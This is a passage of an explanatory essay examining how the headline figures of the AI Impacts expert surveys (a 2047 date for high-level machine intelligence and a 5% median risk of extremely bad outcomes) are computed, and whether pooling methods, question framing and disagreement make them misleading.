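# Do the Headline Medians of AI Expert Surveys Mislead?

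## The surveys and how their headline numbers are calculated

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a questionnaire for researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The questions cover how soon machines will gain various abilities and how good or bad the results will be for people. Most readers know the survey for two numbers from its 2023 round, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 and a median estimate of a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something about as bad.

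Together, the numbers seem to describe a typical AI researcher who expects human-level AI in the late 2040s and sees a small but real chance of disaster. To judge whether many researchers think like that, a reader needs to know how AI Impacts got one year and one percentage from thousands of questionnaires. The year comes from an average of the respondents' probability curves, while the percentage is the middle respondent's answer.

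### Who answered

The 2016 and 2022 rounds surveyed researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the people who had published there the year before (another survey had the other half), and 738 answered. For 2023 the team added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and a journal, JMLR. It wrote to every author whose address it could find and offered each $50 to complete a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports 18,459 working addresses and 2,778 people who answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The wider pool seems to have made little difference to the best-known result, the date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance.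 That date differed by about three months between authors at the two original conferences and authors from the new venues.

A fourth round followed in 2024. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods listed the results as "coming soon", and AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle describes the technology as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Both famous numbers predate this round.

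No respondent answered the whole questionnaire, because AI Impacts had more questions than one person would sit through. The software randomly assigned each respondent to one of many paths, and most questions reached between 5% and 50% of the sample. The 2047 date is therefore based on 1,714 usable answers rather than answers from all 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts reports that people who saw a given question answered it 96% of the time on average, so a low count is not a sign that people refused to answer.

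Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question also makes it possible to test the effect of wording. If the answers to two versions differ by more than sampling noise can explain, the difference must come from the version.

### What the respondents had to date

AI Impacts asked respondents about two milestones instead of "human-level AI", which is a journalist's phrase. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when all occupations are "fully automatable", meaning that for each of them "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do it. For both milestones, AI Impacts told respondents to leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a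 jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Either milestone could therefore be met before firms and governments let machines do the work.

The definitions are close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, but the questions were introduced differently. Respondents who got the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who got the FAOL question were not, and before answering it they had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be replaced.

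AI Impacts also asked for the dates in two ways and assigned half of the respondents to each. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents state in how many years the chance of the milestone will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they state the chance of the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for other milestones. The difference between 40 and 50 years began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it for comparison. Each person answered in only one framing throughout. The two framings should logically give the same dates, but the fixed-years framing gives later dates in every round.

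The pooled forecast, which combines everyone's answers to a question under both framings, has come out as follows.

| Pooled forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Some of these years differ slightly between published versions. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136 in their text and 2138 in a table. The 2022 date for HLMI was 2059 when AI Impacts first released it and later became 2060. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) attributes the change to small changes in code and data cleaning. Both discrepancies are small compared with the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 and the gap of roughly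 seventy years between HLMI and FAOL. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the 10% date moved two years later.

### From three answers to a curve

An invented respondent, A, illustrates the calculation behind the table. She takes the 2023 survey in the fixed-probabilities framing and answers that the chance of HLMI will reach 10% in 6 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 48 years. Her answers give three points on a graph: 10% in 2029, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2071.

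Three points say nothing about the years between them, so AI Impacts fits a curve. It uses the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero today, rises, and flattens out as it nears 100%. Two parameters, its shape and its scale, settle how steep the climb is and how long it takes. For A, a shape of 2 and a scale of 12 years work well. With t as the number of years after 2023, her curve is then

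F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/12) · e^(−t/12)

which comes to 9% after 6 years, 50% after 20 and 91% after 48. The match is close but inexact, as one would expect when two parameters have to serve three points. A respondent in the fixed-years framing goes through the same procedure. Chances of 10%, 25% and 60% within 10, 20 and 40 years are also three points on a graph, and a gamma curve with a scale of 20 years runs near all of them.

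Once everyone has a curve, AI Impacts takes each future year in turn, reads off the probability on every respondent's curve, and averages those probabilities. With n respondents the pooled forecast is

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%.

A has two colleagues, B and C. B expects somewhat faster progress and answers 5, 15 and 35 years, so his even-odds date is 2038. C thinks that machines will never do every task better than people and writes "never" three times. The 2023 team converted such answers to 100,000,000 years, which keeps C's curve at zero over any period of practical interest.

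| Chance of HLMI by | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 20% | 31% | 0% | 17% |
| 2043 | 50% | 65% | 0% | 38% |
| 2051 | 68% | 82% | 0% | 50% |
| 2073 | 92% | 97% | 0% | 63% |

The median of the three people's even-odds dates is A's, 2043, but the pooled forecast doesn't reach 50% until 2051. No one in the group gave that date, and two of the three think HLMI will probably have arrived well before it. C's forecast lowers the average in every year and keeps it from ever rising above 67%.

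The 2047 in the 2023 survey is the same kind of number as the 2051 in this example. It is the year by which 1,714 respondents, on average, put the chance of HLMI at 50%. It is not the median of their individual 50% dates, which could be earlier or later depending on how skewed the answers are. If the answers are far apart, few respondents may hold a view close to the pooled one.

This is easy to forget, partly because of the word "median". Grace and colleagues call 2047 the "median year". That is correct for the pooled curve, since the median of any probability distribution is the point where it reaches 50%, but someone reading about a survey will take the word to refer to the median person. By April 2026, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) was describing both 2047 and the earlier 2060 as a "median estimate" from surveys of researchers. Trade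 press coverage can omit the probability altogether, as in the PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

### What the method adds to the answers

One good reason to average probabilities rather than dates is that a single answer of "never", entered as 100,000,000 years, would outweigh all the others in an average of dates. In an average of probabilities, a respondent who answers "never" contributes a zero, with the same weight as any other answer. Grace and colleagues report that the exact number they used for "never" made no difference to their analysis.

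However, the gamma curve adds assumptions that respondents did not state. Every such curve ends up at 100%, so even a person who doubts that HLMI is possible gets a curve on which it eventually arrives, however late. The curve also extrapolates beyond the last point a respondent supplied, which matters more in practice. In the fixed-years framing, the HLMI question stopped at 40 years, which in 2023 meant 2063, so the HLMI date of 2047 falls within the period respondents were asked about. The fixed-years questions about occupations stopped at 50 years, or 2073, but the pooled FAOL forecast doesn't reach 50% until 2116. For respondents in that framing, the last four decades before 2116 are extrapolated from the fitted curve. For this reason alone, the FAOL date deserves less trust than the HLMI date, regardless of which wording is better.

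The pooled curve can also rise slowly either because each respondent is unsure or because each is quite sure but they disagree, and it looks much the same in both cases. The confidence band that AI Impacts draws around the curve does not help to separate the two. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample, which makes the estimate of the average more precise, and that the forecasts had not converged.

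### The risk figure

The 5% is a true median, taken directly from respondents' answers rather than from curves. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the 2,704 people who answered in 2023, at least half gave the worst outcome a probability of 5% or more, and at least half gave it 5% or less.

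AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey's own results page, sets the medians beside the means.

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% |
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 75%. Medians need not add up to 100%, because each one is the middle answer for a single outcome. That answer usually comes from a different respondent each time, so the five medians together are not anyone's forecast. The mean for the worst outcome is nearly double the median because a minority gave it high probabilities, with 38% of respondents putting it at 10% or more and one in ten putting it at 25% or more.

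Raising the answers above the median does not change it. If everyone who answered above 5% had doubled their figure, the headline would still be 5%. Something like the reverse happened between 2022 and 2023, when the mean probability for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as in 2016.

"Extremely bad" is vague, and extinction is only an example of it, so AI Impacts also asked about extinction more directly. Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". None of the versions included the instruction to suppose that HLMI will exist.

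| Probability that this outcome results from | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The version about loss of control has the highest median, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome. All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment, so none gives a figure for extinction alone, and the popular phrase "a 5% chance of human extinction" describes a narrower outcome than any the respondents were asked about.

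The choice between median and mean affects the headline risk figure more than the choice between versions does. AI Impacts pools the answers about dates by averaging everyone's probabilities. If it had pooled the risk answers the same way, the headline would have been 9% from the question about long-run outcomes, and 14% to 19% from the questions about extinction or disempowerment.

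## The case that one date hides what respondents said

AI Impacts itself published the most detailed criticism of the 2047 date. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) used the raw answers from the 2023 survey to rebuild the calculation in new code, and advised against reducing the result to a single year wherever possible. The criticism is that an average hides how far apart the respondents were and how much their answers depended on which version of the question they got, not that AI Impacts miscalculated.

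### Different groups, same average

Suppose ten researchers each put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 50%. In a second group of ten, five say 10% and five say 90%. The mean forecast is 50% for both groups, although everyone in the first is unsure and everyone in the second is fairly confident. The median is also 50% for both, since the second group's median is the midpoint between 10% and 90%. Anyone using the forecast would want to know which group it came from, because in the second group it would be worth finding out why the two camps disagree. One camp may know something the other doesn't.

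The real respondents disagreed widely. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) and found that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski's chart shades only the middle half because a wider range would convey little. A band holding 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole plot.

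The answers about occupations most resemble the invented second group. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The answers about tasks, which produced the 2047 date, are lopsided and widely scattered but never split as clearly into two clusters.

AI Impacts' published charts give some sense of the spread by showing a random selection of individual forecasts behind the pooled curve. They also show a narrow shaded band around that curve, marked as a 95% confidence interval, which is easy to mistake for the range of opinion. The analysts calculate the band by bootstrapping, which means they repeatedly draw a new sample from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average each time. The band covers the range where 95% of those averages fall, so it estimates how much the average would have moved if chance had picked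 a different set of similar researchers.

With enough respondents, such a band becomes narrow no matter how much they disagree. If 1,714 people were split evenly between 10% and 90%, it would run from about 48% to 52%, even though every answer was 40 points from the middle. With 461 people, the number who answered the HLMI question in 2022, it would run from about 46% to 54%. Adamczewski accepts the survey's own interpretation of the band as correct and worries only that casual readers will misread it.

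### Asking for a year or for a probability

Before any curve-fitting, the 2023 answers under the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings were far apart. In this table "low" and "high" are the 15th and 85th percentiles, so about 70% of the answers to each question lie between them.

| Question | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
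| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

In the fixed-probabilities framing, researchers named the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, and the median was 20 years. In the fixed-years framing, researchers gave the probability of HLMI within a set number of years, and the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The gap remains after the fitted curves are pooled. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years (2040) for the fixed-probabilities framing and in 34 years (2057) for the fixed-years framing. The headline year falls between the two, and it would have been different if respondents had been split differently between the framings.

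The same thing happens with an ordinary milestone like automating the job of a retail salesperson. When respondents were asked for the year by which the odds would be even, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Others were asked for the probability by 2043, and their median answer was 50%, so about half of them gave even odds or less.

Grace and colleagues treat this as a weakness in their own forecasts. They write that if "seemingly unimportant changes in question framing" affect the answers so much, even the pooled answer to any particular question may be a poor guide. They also point out that even the later of the two dates, 34 years away, was closer than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years. The framing effect is therefore too small to account for the shift between those surveys.

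Question wording also complicates claims that experts disagree. Adamczewski's range of 1% to 60% mixes people who answered different versions of the question, and according to the reanalysis, a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. The table suggests that it is both. Among people who answered the identical question about HLMI within 20 years, answers still ranged from 4% at the 15th percentile to 75% at the 85th. It is harder to tell how firmly any of them held their answer, because nobody answered in both framings.

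### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL, 69 years in 2023, is larger still. It exceeded sixty years in all three surveys.

The order seems impossible. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and could well arrive earlier, because many tasks aren't part of any occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it, but they suggest some possible causes.

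The HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, so only respondents to the FAOL question could allow for wars or other catastrophes. This could explain part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but the effect would have to be very large to explain all of it. The pooled forecast for 2051 gives FAOL a 20% chance and HLMI a chance above 50%. If the two milestones are the same event and the instruction is the only difference, respondents must have put the chance of a major disruption before 2051 at 60% or more.

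Another possible explanation is that respondents answered a series of questions about particular jobs before the FAOL question. When asked to name a job likely to be among the last automated, they most often suggested jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well base their FAOL date on it, whereas "every task" brings no particular case to mind. Asking some respondents about FAOL without the earlier job questions would test this.

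Respondents may also see the two milestones as less closely related than the definitions imply. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that respondents might expect society to keep machines out of at least one job. If so, they disregarded the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between 2047 and 2116 "makes no sense" and would mostly treat the HLMI answer as what researchers believe. On this view, the FAOL date is useful only for comparison with other surveys that use similar wording. A separate estimate gives this view some support. AI Impacts asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's rate in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years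 of the pooled HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This check is crude because nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything. One could also argue that the FAOL respondents, who had just thought through four real jobs, considered automation more concretely than the HLMI respondents, who went straight to "every task".

Most readers see only one of the dates. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey's 2024 preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but the pattern fits how well known the HLMI date, 2047, is. Even if HLMI is the better question, someone who reads only that date won't learn that a nearly equivalent question, put to other researchers in the same survey, produced a date in the next century.

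### How to combine the answers

Combining the answers into a single curve also requires choosing what kind of curve to fit to each respondent's three points. The fitted gamma curve sometimes misses one of those points badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor, but replacing them with curves that pass through every point hardly changed the pooled forecast.

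The method of pooling matters more. The median is an obvious alternative to AI Impacts' mean of probabilities, and many forecasters favor a third method, the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The method multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the nth root for n people. For forecasts of 1% and 10% this gives

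√(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 1/30

or a probability of about 3.2%. The next table compares the three methods. With only two forecasts the median equals the mean, so the last two rows add a third forecaster who also says 10%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 10% | 7.0% | 10% | 4.8% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 10% | 6.7% | 10% | 2.3% |

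When the lowest of three forecasts drops from 1% to 0.1%, the mean barely changes and the median doesn't change, but the geometric mean falls by more than half. Its supporters see this as a strength, because a forecaster who says 0.1% presumably has a reason for being so sure, and a method whose result hardly changes loses that information. Another advantage is that if all the forecasters learn the same fact and agree on how strongly it counts, pooling their forecasts before they update gives the same result as pooling afterwards.

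Forecasters replying to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay that argues for the mean, report that the geometric mean and the median both do better than the mean on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. One of them also simulated experts who each observe the same unfolding process at a different random moment. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a method that gives extreme forecasts more weight does better.

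The essay's main objection is that the geometric mean can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome one third, but the geometric mean gives each about 31.5%, for a total of about 94.5%. Rescaling the figures brings the total to 100%, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

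*Average probabilities, not log odds* also warns that extreme answers can come from careless people. A single respondent can move a mean of many probabilities only slightly, but a baseless answer of 0.0000001% can greatly lower a geometric mean. One commenter gives a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which makes the ticket look well worth buying. Another commenter describes a case where the tenth person is right because they looked up the answer. The numbers look the same in both cases, so choosing a method means judging who is likely to be well informed, which is hard when the respondents are experts in AI research rather than forecasting.

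The plain geometric mean of odds does not work on the AI Impacts data. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so a single one pulls the whole group's forecast to 0%. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and pulls the forecast to 100%, and if a group contains both, the result is undefined. Such answers are common. At least 15% of the people who gave a chance of HLMI within ten years said 0%, as did at least half of those who gave one for FAOL. Many fitted curves are also indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in almost any given year.

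Adamczewski tried limiting the extremes, for instance by counting every answer below 1% as 1%, but the results depended heavily on the chosen limit. Adamczewski also found that the mean gives roughly the same results as a geometric mean that counts everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. It would be odd, Adamczewski notes, to distrust answers that extreme in a survey that asks people when the chance will reach 10% and 90%.

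### One combined forecast

Adamczewski chose the median, mainly because it gives the same curve whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability, but reports "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. The reanalysis also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving the two questions equal weight although fewer people answered the one about FAOL. The table compares the result with the dates Adamczewski calculates using AI Impacts' original method.

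| Chance of the milestone | HLMI, original method | FAOL, original method | Both combined, Adamczewski's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 2103 |

The FAOL date of 2110 differs slightly from the published 2116. Switching to the median has little effect on the 50% dates as long as the two questions stay separate, so the move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from merging them. The median has a larger effect at the upper end, where the combined forecast reaches 80% earlier than either question does under the original method.

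Merging the two questions also hides their disagreement. A reader who sees only the combined date, 2073, can't tell that one published date is 26 years earlier and the other 43 years later. If Mowshowitz is right that the FAOL answer is meaningless, merging also mixes it with a meaningful one.

Adamczewski replies that one result will become the headline whatever the authors do, and that publishing two lets readers pick the one that suits them. AI Impacts also already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who opposes merging would, to be consistent, have to keep those apart too. The point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't make 2073 more informative. The reanalysis itself reports only "moderate" confidence in merging the questions, but "very high" confidence in showing the range of responses.

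Its recommended wording for the results reflects this. The full version gives the 20% and 80% dates, says that experts disagreed substantially, and reports the middle half of the answers for both years, but omits the 50% date. For a very short summary, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That is better than a single year, but it leaves out the disagreement. A quarter of the respondents gave full automation more than a 60% chance of becoming feasible before 2048, and another quarter gave it less than a 25% chance by 2103.

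## The case that pooled answers are still useful, tested against events

Katja Grace, who has led every round of the AI Impacts survey, doesn't defend the 2047 date as an accurate forecast. In AI Impacts' 2025 FAQ, she writes that there "seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. She also concedes that the answers are inconsistent and vary so widely that individual respondents must, on average, be fairly inaccurate.

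Grace first argues that surveys are useful as evidence of what AI researchers believe. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about it wiping out humanity, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. A survey can refute that claim even if the respondents are poor forecasters. She also argues that surveys can inform decisions. A government choosing between regulating a technology and rushing it is already betting on the size of the benefits and harms. When there is no trustworthy quantitative model, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. Even so, she thinks a worrying number usually calls for urgent further analysis rather than action on the exact figure.

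Honest answers from a reasonable sample are enough to show what experts think, but pooled guesses help a government make decisions only if they also contain some information about the future.

### What a survey can establish about opinion

Two articles in MIT Technology Review in 2016 drew opposite conclusions about what AI experts believed. The dispute began with *Superintelligence*, the book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom combined four surveys into a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* that Bostrom's respondents included people at a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. Etzioni wanted the view of leading researchers, so he had the Association for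 the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) put one question to 193 of its fellows, of whom 80 answered.

The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) infers that the fellows had to pick one of four options. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

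In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he thought the risk serious. Bostrom had asked about outcomes in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni's and Bostrom's dates didn't conflict either, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could equally have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

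Etzioni agreed in his published response that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and left the remaining differences to be settled over time. Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point. A poll about when superintelligence will arrive can't settle whether experts are worried about it, because a researcher can expect it in 2100 and fear it, or expect it in 2030 and look forward to it.

AI Impacts asks about dates and outcomes separately, and the answers show that optimism and worry overlap. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. The surveys also ask whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority, which respondents can answer without any skill at forecasting. The share who agreed rose from 49% in 2016 to 70%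 in 2023.

The dates are also evidence of expert opinion, if one looks at their range. Writing about the 2016 survey on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander pointed out that several experts were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Despite this disagreement, the answers disproved a claim Alexander had often heard, that no serious researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050.

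### How one funder weighed the survey

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, had to decide how much weight to give such dates. In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, its co-CEO at the time, listed the 2016 survey as one of several angles for forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
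|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, HLMI question | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Cost of training a brain-sized model | over 10% | 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
| Effort spent on AI so far without success | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | over 10% | 50% | about two thirds |

Karnofsky's own figures are close to the survey's, but he didn't get them from it. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he called the survey consistent with his probabilities "though potentially not very informative", and found the estimate from training costs more useful. He took the gap between HLMI and FAOL as a sign that respondents hadn't thought very hard. He also found it inconsistent that the 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers around 2104, more than forty years after HLMI, although HLMI covers AI research.

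Karnofsky also rejected relying only on AI researchers. He compared it to asking companies that develop solar energy or extract oil to forecast climate change, since they know part of the picture but forecasting is a different activity from building things. The survey did give him some assurance that his forecast didn't contradict an expert consensus. He thought there was no consensus, and that no field of experts had formed around the question.

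Open Philanthropy went on to recommend a $345,000 grant to AI Impacts for an expert survey. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the grant to August 2023, two months before that year's survey round. A funder concerned about AI risk might seem to give AI Impacts a motive to find worried researchers. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to get, and that much of what AI Impacts raised for the survey went to respondents.

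### Changes from one round to the next

Karnofsky objects that answers to related questions don't fit together. Comparing answers to the same question across years partly avoids this problem. If the wording of the HLMI question leads to dates that are too early, and the wording of the FAOL question leads to dates that are too late, each will do so in every survey. A change in opinion should still show up in the answers to both.

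Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor (FAOL). Grace and colleagues tested both shifts among respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing and found them statistically significant. The question wording hadn't changed, and the newly added venues made little difference. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

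The same respondents barely moved their forecasts for narrower tasks. Across 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. These dates had less room to move, since a task that people expect in six years can't arrive 13 years sooner, so it makes more sense to compare how long respondents expected to wait. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 to 93, both cuts of slightly more than a third. For the narrower tasks, a year had passed and the dates had come forward by another year, so the wait fell by about two years from about six. That is also roughly a third, although the six years is an average of median answers rather than of pooled forecasts.

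So respondents seem to have shortened their timelines for all tasks by about the same proportion. They may have concluded that AI progress in general was faster than they had thought, which would be worth knowing. They may also have been influenced by the mood of a year in which AI was constantly in the news. Either could produce a uniform cut without anyone rethinking a particular task.

Another difficulty is that each round reaches mostly different people. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by Alexander, puts the number who answered in both 2016 and 2022 at 45 out of about 740. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, avoids this by questioning the same people repeatedly, in what *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as monthly surveys of experts and the public. In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on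 a ten-point scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% went up by more and 11% went down by more. The averages moved modestly in the same direction as the AI Impacts shift, but many individuals went the other way.

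### Forecasts that events have graded

Nobody can yet check the HLMI forecast, but the AI Impacts survey also covers tasks that machines have since mastered. In 2023 Alexander judged which of the 32 tasks from the 2016 and 2022 rounds AI had achieved. This table gives some of the results, with the date by which the median respondent gave AI even odds of achieving each task.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved by 2023? |
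|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code from examples | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as shop staff | 2021–22 | 2027 | No |

The 2016 group did well. By Alexander's count, six of its dates were too early and six too late, and only the *Angry Birds* forecast was badly wrong. The 2022 group did much worse, with nine tasks achieved before the dates it gave. Respondents gave future dates for things that had already happened, such as a poker program beating leading professionals in 2019. AI Impacts had kept the poker question only so that the two surveys would match.

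Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. Platt's law, an old joke about AI forecasts, is that transformative AI is always about 30 years away. People with no real model of a problem may pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something hard but not impossible, and give the same number whenever anyone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date for a task moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. The habit did no harm in 2016, when many of these tasks were about five years away, but by 2022 some were only months away.

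But the tally of nine to nothing overstates the failure. The earliest date in the 2022 list was 2024, so in 2023 a forecast could be proved too late but not too early. Five of the nine successes also came from one product, ChatGPT, so they aren't nine separate tests. The grading is loose too, since Alexander's comparison for 2016 counts two tasks as achieved (transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a scene from video) that the comparison for 2022 counts as unachieved.

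A better measure is the probability the 2022 group had given each task of being achieved so soon. For eight of the nine tasks, it was less than 10%. If such forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever be achieved that early, but eight had been within about a year. Even after allowing for the one-sided count, the group was too pessimistic about what language models could do. It also ranked the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order of achievement.

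Forecasts about mathematics have since missed by more. The 2016 respondents didn't expect AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, until 2051, or to prove theorems worthy of top journals until 2066. By 2022 the dates were 2027 and 2037, a much bigger revision than for most other tasks, and in the right direction. The 2023 survey added a harder milestone, in which an AI system is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and has to solve one "without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward.

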